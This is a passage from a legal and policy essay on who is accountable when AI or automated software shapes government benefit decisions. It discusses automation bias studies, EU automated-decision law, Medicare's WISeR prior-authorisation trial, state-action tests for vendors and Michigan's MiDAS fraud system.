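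The doctrine mostly limits what Congress and federal agencies may delegate, so a county would usually be subject to its own state's version, which can be stricter. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that charged cotton growers for pest control. The court listed eight factors, including whether officials meaningfully review the private body's actions, whether that body applies the law to particular individuals, and whether it has a financial interest that may conflict with its public role. A Texas claimant could therefore challenge the quality of the caseworker's review, which matters little under the federal test.

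Gillian Metzger, a constitutional scholar, proposed a different test in *Privatization as Delegation* (2003). She thought courts focused too much on whether a company was entangled enough with government for its conduct to count as the state's, and too little on the power that privatisation gives companies over other people. For example, a managed-care company that decides which treatments a public insurance programme will cover controls patients' access to a public benefit, much as an agency would. Metzger argued that courts should ask whether a company acts on the government's behalf towards third parties. If it does, the government would have to provide an adequate way to enforce the constitutional limits that bind its own officials. The government could choose the method, such as reviewing the company's decisions itself or giving the people affected a right to sue.

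This test would give less weight to the caseworker's power to say no and more to the claimant's chances of getting the mistake corrected. A county whose caseworkers approved everything might still pass if it ran a quick appeal in which people could see and dispute the figures, while a county with conscientious caseworkers but no usable appeal might fail. The test seems closer to what a claimant needs, but courts have mostly kept delegation and state action as separate questions, as they were when Metzger wrote.

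### What an official's approval is worth

*Morgan v. United States* (1936) requires more than a signature from the official who decides. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees of livestock dealers in Kansas City, and the dealers said he had not considered the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift and summarise the evidence, but the Secretary had to weigh it himself. When the dispute came back in 1941, however, the Court said nobody should have questioned him about how he reached his decision, which makes the rule hard to enforce. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a member of the immigration appeals board had decided more than 50 cases in one day, or roughly one every ten minutes. A federal appeals court would not infer from this that he had failed to review them.

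Some sign-offs are too fast for such a presumption to be believable. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, after software flagged the claims, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, the software was making those decisions, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

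The county's caseworkers have minutes to review a case, and whether that is enough depends on what the screen shows. If it shows the monthly income the assistant recorded next to the payslip it came from, a caseworker could spot the back wages in well under a minute, but without that display even half an hour might not be enough.

Caseworkers also need to be able to reject the software's result without suffering for it. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that lack of time and fear of their supervisors were among the reasons. So few changes could also mean that the sorting was good, as the Supreme Court pointed out about the FCC. The county could find out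 by testing its caseworkers, as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. It could slip files with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch.

Experiments suggest that a public body should not assume its officials will catch most of a system's errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that announced when they needed to act. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without the aid. When the aid told them to do something the instruments contradicted, they did it about two-thirds of the time.

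Experts are better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they don't do so reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

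Not all the evidence points this way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which people made a decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, though they may have deferred too much to both. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff overrode the wrong scores more often than the correct ones. They had their own sources, including what the caller had told them, so they had a reason to disagree.

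The radiologists had the complete image and still deferred, so having the information is not always enough either. A payslip is probably easier to check against than a faint shadow on a mammogram, because it settles the matter. The county's caseworkers would therefore be better placed to catch a misread income than the radiologists were to catch an error, as long as they looked. They would be worse placed than the radiologists if the assistant gave an opinion on something like whether a claimant was being honest.

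In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also thought that the policies do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to justify a flawed system and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who operate it. Under his proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and that there is evidence its proposed form of oversight works, before using the algorithm. The public could then review that justification. The county would therefore have to run something like the planted-file test before it bought the assistant, and if caseworkers missed most of the mistakes, it could not count their approval as a safeguard.

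Green's argument does not require removing the human. Caseworkers who catch a third of the mistakes still help the people those mistakes would have affected, but the county should not describe their approval as what makes the system safe.

A caseworker who approves a bad recommendation may take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control, and so protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close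 it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and many accounts blamed them.

The county could easily do the same. Disciplining the caseworker would look like accountability but leave the time limit, the screen and the vendor's instructions unchanged. An organisation can avoid this by asking what the caseworker could have noticed in the time allowed. If the answer is very little, the people who set up the review are more to blame.

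### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law reaches the company more directly. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has consented to it. In those cases, the person usually has a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

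A company that supplies a score can argue that it never decides anything. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, made this argument after a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only an outline of its method, citing trade secrecy. The German court that heard the case observed that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank would not know how the score was produced.

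Under *SCHUFA*, evidence of how often an official actually follows the advice is decisive, whereas under *Consumers' Research* it does not matter. A county caseworker who approves nearly everything would be a problem for a European agency, even if the caseworker were formally free to refuse each time. Britain no longer follows the EU court, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moves in a similar direction by treating a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

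The SCHUFA ruling would not necessarily make the county's vendor answerable, though. SCHUFA collects data on its own account and sells scores to many banks, which makes it a controller, with the main legal duties. A vendor that processes claimants' files only on a county's instructions would usually be a processor, with fewer duties. The protections would then apply to the county, which could not escape them by pointing to the caseworker's approval. The developer would be even less likely to be answerable, since it holds no file on the claimant and sends no score to the county. The phrase "draws strongly" is also vague, so a bank or agency that relies on a score along with several other factors could argue that it falls outside the ruling.

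### Medicare's private reviewers

A large US trial that began in January 2026 raises these questions. Original Medicare, the public insurance that mostly covers people aged 65 and over, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced the six-year trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). In six states, private companies use AI and other software to review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

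A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating the patient, or treat the patient and submit a claim, which the company reviews before Medicare pays. CMS set out the safeguards in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as needed and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS can audit the companies, cut their pay for poor decisions or remove them.

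Clinicians employed by the companies review the refusals, so no government official signs them. The regional contractors that process Medicare's claims are also private insurers, and they must follow the WISeR company's conclusion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from those contractors to the companies. WISeR is weaker on this point than the county, where a caseworker at least has to approve each recommendation.

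Appeals give public officials some control, but only late in the process. A patient cannot appeal a refusal made before treatment. According to CMS, the doctor must first provide the treatment, bill for it and have the claim denied. The patient will usually have received a notice before treatment that Medicare is likely to refuse payment, and so has to risk being billed. Private contractors handle the first two stages of a Medicare appeal, so a federal official may not see the case until the third.

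The companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and nothing for an approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has campaigned against WISeR, puts the maximum at 20%. To calculate the saving on each request, CMS takes the average payment for that kind of claim and reduces it by the share that regional contractors used to refuse. If the average payment is $1,000, contractors used to refuse 3% of claims and the company's share is 20%, each refusal that stands earns the company $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.20, or $194, before an adjustment for quality.

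CMS tried to limit the incentive to refuse treatment. It pays only once for repeated refusals of the same treatment within 120 days, holds back payment if the doctor resubmits, and takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. These checks work only when somebody contests the refusal. If the patient gives up, the company earns the same $194 for a mistaken refusal as for a correct one, unless an audit finds the mistake. The regional contractors have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing claims.

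CMS does have a case for trying this. In its request for applications, it cites estimates that about a quarter of American health spending is wasteful, and an earlier trial of advance approval for routine ambulance trips that found no rise in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. But that trial did not pay reviewers from the savings, so it cannot show whether paying them that way is safe.

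The early administrative results were poor. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned whether Virtix Health, in Washington state, was following the programme's guidance, because of its denial patterns. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said that its clinical reviews were unaffected.

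The letters do not show that patients went without treatment they needed. Hanson also reports that an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, quotes a description of the trial as "horrendous". Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials alone does not show whether the companies are making wrong decisions, because CMS created the programme to refuse some requests. It would help to know how many refusals the companies reversed when doctors resubmitted the requests, a figure CMS planned to collect.

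Much of this became public only because EFF (2026) sued CMS in March for records about the programme. EFF has since published roughly 1,000 pages (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*) and about 800 more (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). The companies have been reluctant to answer for the programme themselves. When Think Global Health sought information for *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, the head of one company, Humata, wrote that CMS was better placed to discuss refusal rates, and a spokesperson for another, Cohere Health, also referred questions to CMS. CMS can make the companies explain themselves, and did, but patients had no part in that exchange.

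EFF's lawsuit asks for documents and does not challenge WISeR. A patient who did challenge it could argue that its refusals take effect without the agency approval that the Supreme Court relied on in *Consumers’ Research*. The government would answer that the companies only apply its coverage rules, that it can audit and dismiss them, and that officials make the final decision on appeal. It could add that private insurers have decided Medicare claims since the programme began in the 1960s.

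The way the companies are paid may be easier to challenge. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld Medicare hearings run by officers whom private insurers had chosen, partly because the insurers paid claims out of federal money and so had nothing to gain from refusing them, whereas WISeR's companies do. A patient might still lose, because courts tolerate more self-interest in whoever makes an initial decision than in whoever hears the appeal, but this argument does not require proof that a clinician deferred to the software.

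So far the main challenge has come through Congress. The health department maintained that the notice creating WISeR was only guidance and changed nobody's rights. GAO disagreed in May 2026, partly because the new reviewers and their pay could change which claims succeed, and concluded that the department should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, on party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the notice (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). According to Hanson, a committee of the Republican-led House had approved a ban on funding the programme a month earlier, but that bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, expiring on 11 December 2026, that left WISeR running.

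## When a vendor is treated as the state

Claimants bring due process and delegation challenges against public bodies. A claimant who wants to hold the vendor responsible for violating her constitutional rights has to show state action, meaning that a court can attribute the vendor's conduct to the state.

She would normally sue under Section 1983, a federal statute from 1871. It allows suits against anyone who violates a person's federal rights while acting "under color of" state law, and conduct that counts as state action meets that condition. If she wins, she can recover damages and usually her lawyers' fees, and the court can order the defendant to change its practices. The county's claimant has good reason to try this because contract and negligence law may give her nothing against the vendor.

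### Three tests for state action

Courts mostly use three tests to decide whether a company acts for the state, and have never settled on one. Under the public function test, a company acts for the state when it exercises a power that only governments have traditionally held. Under the compulsion test, it does so when officials force its choice, or encourage it so strongly that the choice is really theirs. Under the joint participation test, it does so when it works closely enough with officials on the conduct that caused the harm.

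People who want to hold vendors liable under Section 1983 rely most on the U.S. Supreme Court's *West v. Atkins* (1988). Quincy West, a North Carolina prisoner, had torn his Achilles tendon. Samuel Atkins, a private doctor whom the state paid to run two clinics a week at the prison hospital, treated him with casts. West alleged that Atkins had acknowledged he needed surgery but refused to schedule it. The lower courts dismissed the case because Atkins was a contractor using his own professional judgement. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Atkins's function in the prison system, not the terms of his employment, determined whether he acted for the state. The state owed its prisoners medical care, it had delegated that duty to Atkins, and West could not go to another doctor.

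In *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat private insurers as the state. Pennsylvania let workers' compensation insurers withhold payment for a treatment while reviewers decided whether it was reasonable and necessary. The Court held that the decision to withhold payment was the insurer's own, even though the state regulated insurers extensively. Pennsylvania had no duty to provide treatment or benefits to injured workers itself, so it had not delegated such a duty to the insurers.

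Very few functions pass the public function test, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public-access cable channels. The nonprofit suspended two producers who had made a film criticising it, and they sued it for violating their freedom of speech but lost by five votes to four. The majority gave running elections and operating a company town as examples of functions that qualify, and listed many more that do not, such as administering insurance payments, operating nursing homes and supplying electricity. A company also does not become a state actor merely because it has a government contract, receives public money or is heavily regulated.

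The majority did not overrule *West*. It explained in a footnote that a private party may count as the state when the government has outsourced one of its constitutional obligations, and that the city had no obligation to run television channels. The dissenters argued that the city had to respect free speech on the channels once it opened them to the public, and that the nonprofit took over that duty when it took the job of running them.

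The leading compulsion case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). Nursing homes in New York were moving Medicaid patients to facilities that provided less care, and the patients sued state officials over the lack of proper notice or a hearing. The state required doctors to score each patient on a form. The Court held that the transfers were not the state's doing, because "the physicians, and not the forms," made the decisions, and a doctor could admit a patient despite a low score. It made no difference that the state paid for most of the patients or accepted the homes' decisions.

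Joint participation can be brief or long-standing. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil*, decided on the same day as *Blum*, the Court held that a creditor had acted jointly with the state by using a state procedure to have a debtor's property seized. *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001) involved a private association that regulated school sports. Most of its members were public schools, and public school officials did nearly all its work. The Court found "pervasive entwinement" and treated the association as a state actor. It described attribution as "a matter of normative judgment", which leaves room for policy arguments, including ones that favour a company. LSU Law's *Liability of State Contractors* notes that a court may find a countervailing reason not to attribute the conduct to government.

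### The argument for including AI vendors

Crawford and Schultz want courts to treat vendors as state actors when their AI systems directly influence government decisions. They argue that such vendors provide the "core logic, justification, or action" that leads to the constitutional harm, whereas an operating system, word processor or web browser helps officials do their work. One of their examples is the tool that scores calls to Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. It uses about 100 criteria from eight databases to rank the danger to a child from 1 to 20, a judgement staff would otherwise have to make themselves.

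Crawford and Schultz also argue that agencies often cannot explain or repair these systems. They describe the states that lost the Medicaid cases as little more than a shell around unconstitutional activity that private companies had designed. An order against an agency does not bind the company best placed to correct the error. They conclude that vendors should be in the same position as Atkins. If prison doctors were not liable, a state could escape the Constitution by hiring contractors, and the doctors would have less reason to take care.

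They do not make this argument for every vendor. They think it is strongest when the agency lacks the knowledge or power to put things right, as in Houston, where nobody at the school district could explain the teachers' scores. It is also stronger when the vendor faces little liability under other law. In Michigan, a judge let constitutional claims against vendors proceed but dismissed the claims under state tort law in the same decision. The third condition is that the dispute depends on information the vendor keeps secret, because claimants can get evidence more easily from a defendant than from an outsider. SAS let the Houston union's expert examine its system only at SAS's office, on a SAS laptop, with a pad and pen for notes.

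### A hammer or a doctor

Crawford and Schultz accept that a company does not become a state actor by selling the government a hammer, or by selling a prison hospital a scalpel or an X-ray machine. They think a vendor is more like Atkins if its system is meant to "support or take on a role" in an official's decision. That is a broad description, since a calculator supports a caseworker's decision too. It would be more precise to ask who exercises judgement. A program that adds up payslips exercises none. The county's assistant had to interpret a payment of back wages and apply an income rule to it, which used to be the caseworker's job. (A simple formula can also contain a judgement, if its designers had to decide how much each answer should count.)

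The comparison with Atkins is weaker on supervision. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted, North Carolina's regulations made clinical judgement the prison doctor's "sole province". No official had to approve his decision about surgery, whereas the county's vendor only sends a recommendation to a caseworker. The vendor is perhaps more like a specialist who reads a scan and reports to the prison doctor. The reasoning in *West* could cover that specialist, but the Court did not have to decide the point.

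A vendor would also cite *Blum* to argue that caseworkers, not software, make the decisions, just as doctors rather than forms did in that case. But the patients in *Blum* wanted state officials to answer for decisions that private doctors had made. In the county, a public employee stopped the payments, so the state clearly acted, and the claimant only has to show that the vendor took part. The form was also quite different from the assistant. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, only five of the form's eleven questions about the patient's condition called for numbers, and a doctor supplied the answers. The majority reasoned that the other six would have been pointless if the score settled the matter. A vendor whose score did settle the matter would therefore have a harder case to make.

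Justice William Brennan, who dissented, thought the majority had the facts wrong. He believed that the two levels of nursing care existed mainly to save money and that the state had written the standards for choosing between them. He pointed out that fewer than 10% of Medicaid's long-term patients in states such as Maine and Oregon were in the more expensive kind of home, compared with nearly 90% in Florida and Georgia. Medical need could hardly explain that difference. If responsibility depends on who supplies the standards, a vendor whose software supplies them to caseworkers bears much of it. Only one other justice joined Brennan, though, so a claimant cannot rely on this reasoning.

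The analogy survives *Blum*, but the caseworker's actual freedom to reject a recommendation matters. Crawford and Schultz concede as much about criminal risk scores, because a judge can disregard a score. The county's claimant would need evidence that caseworkers hardly ever rejected a recommendation. Awkwardly, the same product could then make its vendor a state actor in one county and not in the next, depending on how carefully each county's staff checked it. The vendor has some influence over that checking, because it designs the screen and could record how often caseworkers disagree with the assistant.

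Some vendors supply human judgement along with the software. ShotSpotter detects gunfire using microphones, and one of the company's analysts reviews an alert before the police act on it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses Williams, a Chicago man who spent nearly a year in jail after police arrested him based on an alert. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. He sued the city, and in 2023 a federal judge allowed most of his claims to proceed.

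Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map how each party's choices, including the vendor's design and the city's policy of relying on the alerts, contributed to such an injury. This would help a court with causation, but a company can contribute to a constitutional injury without acting for the state, and they do not apply the three tests to the vendor. They do cite testimony that bears on those tests, given in criminal cases by a ShotSpotter analyst, that the company changed how it classified sounds on customers' instructions. Changing an assessment because the police asked looks much more like joint participation than selling them software does.

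### Explanations, repairs and court orders

Houston and Arkansas could not explain systems that outsiders had built, but Idaho's own staff wrote its formulas, so a rule about vendors would not have helped there. Even with a vendor's system, the agency's ignorance is partly its own fault, because it could have insisted on an explanation before buying. If courts held vendors liable because agencies did not understand a system well enough, agencies might have less reason to learn about it. But Crawford and Schultz do not propose to excuse agencies, and a vendor that could be sued would have a reason to explain its product properly.

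*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) cites Crawford and Schultz but puts the responsibility on government instead. It argues that when a state uses a system to allocate benefits or impose penalties, that use is state action and the state is liable, whoever designed the system. The vendor would not be part of the case.

That is a disadvantage when something needs repairing. A federal court order also binds outsiders who knowingly help a party disobey it, so the vendor could not help the county carry on as before. But the court could not make the vendor rewrite its software unless the vendor was a party. Making it a defendant would solve this for the plaintiffs, though not necessarily for claimants elsewhere. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to give relief broader than the plaintiffs need. A vendor that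 lost one case could still face claims everywhere else its product was used.

Secrecy is a less convincing reason to treat vendors as the state. Courts can order outsiders to a lawsuit to produce evidence, and SAS did give the union's expert access, on its own terms. Suing the vendor mainly gives a claimant leverage, because a judge can punish a defendant that withholds evidence, for example by treating the disputed facts as proved.

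### Would suppliers stop selling?

If every sale to a government exposed a vendor to constitutional lawsuits, some vendors would charge more and others leave, as the publisher of Idaho's assessment was prepared to do. In *Halleck*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave a related reason for keeping state action narrow. Many private organisations hold government contracts, and if that made them state actors, they would lose freedoms the Constitution is supposed to protect.

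The second worry is easier to answer. Courts attribute specific conduct to the state, so a vendor could be a state actor when its system recommends ending someone's benefits and a private company when it hires staff or turns down a customer. There is also some evidence that suppliers would not leave, since states have kept hiring private companies to treat prisoners in the decades since *West*. That is only modest reassurance, because prisons need doctors, whereas counties can process benefits without an AI assistant.

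Governments can also help vendors bear the risk. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a North Carolina statute provided legal representation and protection from liability for people whom prisoners sued under Section 1983 over medical care, and the state's attorney general represented Atkins. A county could offer its vendor something similar. But if the county covered the whole cost, taxpayers would be paying again, and the vendor would lose much of the incentive Crawford and Schultz want to give it.

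### The county's vendor and its developer

The county's vendor could plausibly be a state actor, but the claimant would struggle with each test. On the public function test, she would argue that the vendor helps decide who is entitled to public benefits, which only governments do. The vendor would reply that it processes documents, as thousands of businesses do. The producers in *Halleck* tried to describe their case more broadly, as one about running a public forum instead of cable channels, and the majority rejected that description. Private insurers have also long processed Medicare claims, which does not help her.

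A claimant has a stronger argument that the county has outsourced a constitutional obligation, as in *West*. The Constitution does not require the county to pay benefits, but it does require notice before the county stops them. If the vendor's software also writes the letters to claimants, the vendor has taken on part of that duty. If the software only calculates income, a court may see the task as ordinary office work.

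In *West*, the Court explained that a private decision may count as the state's if it follows "some rule of decision for which the State is responsible". Oddly, this compulsion test would cover a vendor that simply programmed the county's own rule for back wages, although such a vendor bears the least responsibility. The vendor in this case wrote the instructions itself, so the claimant would have to rely on joint participation. She would need to know what the vendor did after the sale. If its staff adjusted the assistant to the county's files, tested it with officials and kept it running, she has a much better argument than if it sold the county a standard subscription.

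Winning this argument would allow her to sue the vendor, but she would still have to prove that it violated her rights. Due process guarantees a fair procedure, not a correct result, so if the county had sent her a clear letter and held a prompt hearing before it stopped the payments, the misread payslip would not violate the Constitution. Carelessness is not enough either. West had to show that Atkins was deliberately indifferent to a serious medical need, since ordinary malpractice does not violate the Constitution, and in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official's negligence is not a deprivation of due process. A vendor that merely failed to test its assistant on irregular wages might therefore win even if it was a state actor.

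The developer is a much less likely defendant, even by Crawford and Schultz's account. In a footnote, they say that their argument would not affect suppliers of general-purpose software "or even general-purpose AI". They cite *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), in which the Supreme Court held that a heavily regulated electricity company was not a state actor. The exemption fits their focus on systems that vendors design specifically for government work. The developer built its model for general use, has no contract with the county and, unlike Atkins, never agreed to perform a public duty.

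But the exemption does not fit easily with their claim about core logic. When they wrote in 2019, an agency could not buy a general-purpose model that would read a payslip and recommend whether to end someone's benefits. The county's assistant gets most of that ability from the developer. If supplying the logic of a decision makes a company a state actor, the developer would seem to qualify, because it supplies much of that logic. If the company must also have designed its product for government, the developer is exempt, along with a growing share of the technology that agencies use. The second reading is closer to the case law, because the Supreme Court relied so heavily on the fact that Atkins had accepted the state's duty.

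The developer could not rely solely on having no contract with the county. In *Conner v. Donnelly*, reproduced on Justia, a trial judge dismissed a Virginia prisoner's claim because the doctor who had treated him had no contract with the state. A federal appeals court reversed in 1994 because the doctor was doing the same job as Atkins. But that doctor knew he was treating a prisoner for the state, while the developer has never heard of the claimant.

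Recent attempts to have courts treat companies that serve the general public as state actors have had little success. *TikTok Isn't a U.S. State Actor (So Far)* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a federal court in California rejected a claim in January 2026 that TikTok had become a U.S. government actor. The plaintiff relied on the law Congress had passed to ban the app over its ties to China. The ruling is of little use to a benefits vendor because TikTok was not supplying anything to a public body, but a developer could cite it.

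A developer could still lose the exemption by doing the vendor's work, for example by training a version of its model on benefits files or sending engineers to help the county set up the assistant. But if the county's own staff built an assistant directly on a general-purpose model, the claimant might have no company to sue under Section 1983.

### Limits on damages

Section 1983 applies to people acting under state law, so it does not normally cover a company that works for a federal agency. The nearest equivalent comes from *Bivens* (1971), in which the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal officers for violating his constitutional rights. In *Correctional Services Corporation v. Malesko* (2001), the Court refused by five votes to four to allow such claims against companies. John Malesko, a federal prisoner with a heart condition, was living in a halfway house the company ran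 for the government. He said an employee had made him climb the stairs instead of using the lift, and that he had a heart attack and fell.

The majority reasoned that *Bivens* was meant to deter individual officers, and that prisoners who could sue the company would no longer bother to sue the individual. A prisoner in a government-run facility could not sue the agency for damages either, and Malesko had other options, including an ordinary negligence claim. Crawford and Schultz cite the decision only for its statement that court orders are the proper way to stop an organisation from acting unconstitutionally, but the decision also limits their proposal considerably. Even if a court decided that the companies reviewing Medicare requests under WISeR were state actors, a patient could seek an order against them but not constitutional damages for months of pain.

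The main obstacle to holding state and county contractors liable is a rule that the Supreme Court first applied to cities. Most employers have to pay for the harm their employees carelessly cause at work. But in *Monell v. New York City Department of Social Services* (1978), the Court held that a city is liable under Section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation of rights. Many federal appeals courts now apply this rule to private companies acting for the state.

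The rule can leave a claimant with nobody to hold liable when responsibility is spread among many people. In *Shields v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2014), a prisoner injured himself lifting weights and did not get surgery in time. A private company ran the prison's medical care, and several doctors had seen him, but none had done enough wrong to be individually liable. The company could be liable only if its own policy was to blame, and he could not show that. The appeals court ruled against him because it considered itself bound by earlier decisions, but it questioned whether companies should benefit from the rule.

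The rule may be less of an obstacle when software causes the harm, because software treats every claimant as the vendor set it up to, while an employee who ignores instructions may be acting alone. If the county's vendor had instructed the assistant to count every payment as monthly income, a court could easily call that a policy. Instead, the model misread the payslip and the vendor had never tested for the mistake, so the claimant would have to argue that the failure to test was itself a policy. Courts accept that argument only if the defendant ignored a known or obvious danger. Complaints from other counties would be her best evidence, which gives the vendor a reason not to collect them.

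## Proving that a vendor caused the harm: Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Even a vendor that acts for the state is liable only if it helped to cause the violation of someone's rights. Federal judges spent nearly seven years on that question in *Cahoo v. SAS*, a lawsuit over software that falsely accused thousands of unemployed people in Michigan of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the software, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), to run fraud cases from first suspicion to debt collection. MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. Five people sued agency officials and three companies that had worked on the project.

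### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS went into use in October 2013. Judge David Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* that it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written for deciding when someone had committed fraud. A fraud case began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when the software found a mismatch between a person's benefits and the wages that employers had reported. The software searched six years back, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming benefits.

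To look for mismatches, MiDAS spread a quarter's income evenly across its weeks. A dissenting judge in a 2023 appeal gave the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would record $100 for each of the quarter's 13 weeks, so she would appear to have earned money while claiming benefits in January. The county's assistant makes a similar mistake when it treats one payment of back wages as regular income. Khadija Cole, one of the five who sued, received a notice that she had earned $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency wanted back $362 for each of those weeks, plus a penalty of four times the total.

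MiDAS next sent the person a questionnaire, which never used the word "fraud" or explained what the agency suspected. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". The questionnaire then asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. Choosing "I needed the money" or saying that someone else had filed the claim led to a finding of fraud. Four other answers, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a finding of fraud. Only "other" took the case out of the automatic process. People who did not reply in time, usually within ten days, also received a finding of fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic findings resulted from people not replying in time.

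Three letters followed. One accused the person of intentionally misleading the agency, another explained why they had not been entitled to benefits, and the last demanded money. The penalty could reach four times the benefits, and interest ran at 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. If nobody appealed within 30 days and the debt went unpaid, the software began collecting from tax refunds and wages. It sent letters to the address on file, and thousands came back undelivered. State auditors found that the agency left more than 90% of calls to the number on the letters unanswered.

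Staff took part in some cases. MiDAS recorded "batch" beside each step it carried out and an employee's name beside the others. An employee opened the cases against Kristen Mendyk, but "batch" closed them within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appeared beside every step but one. The vendors argued that people had therefore decided most of the plaintiffs' cases. Lawson thought this made little difference, because staff had to apply the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to reply.

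The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after employees reported that the software was treating matters such as late filing as fraud. In September the Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system could not make such findings, and in November it concluded that the practice had violated federal law. To settle an earlier lawsuit, the agency agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on a discrepancy a computer had found.

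### How many false accusations there were

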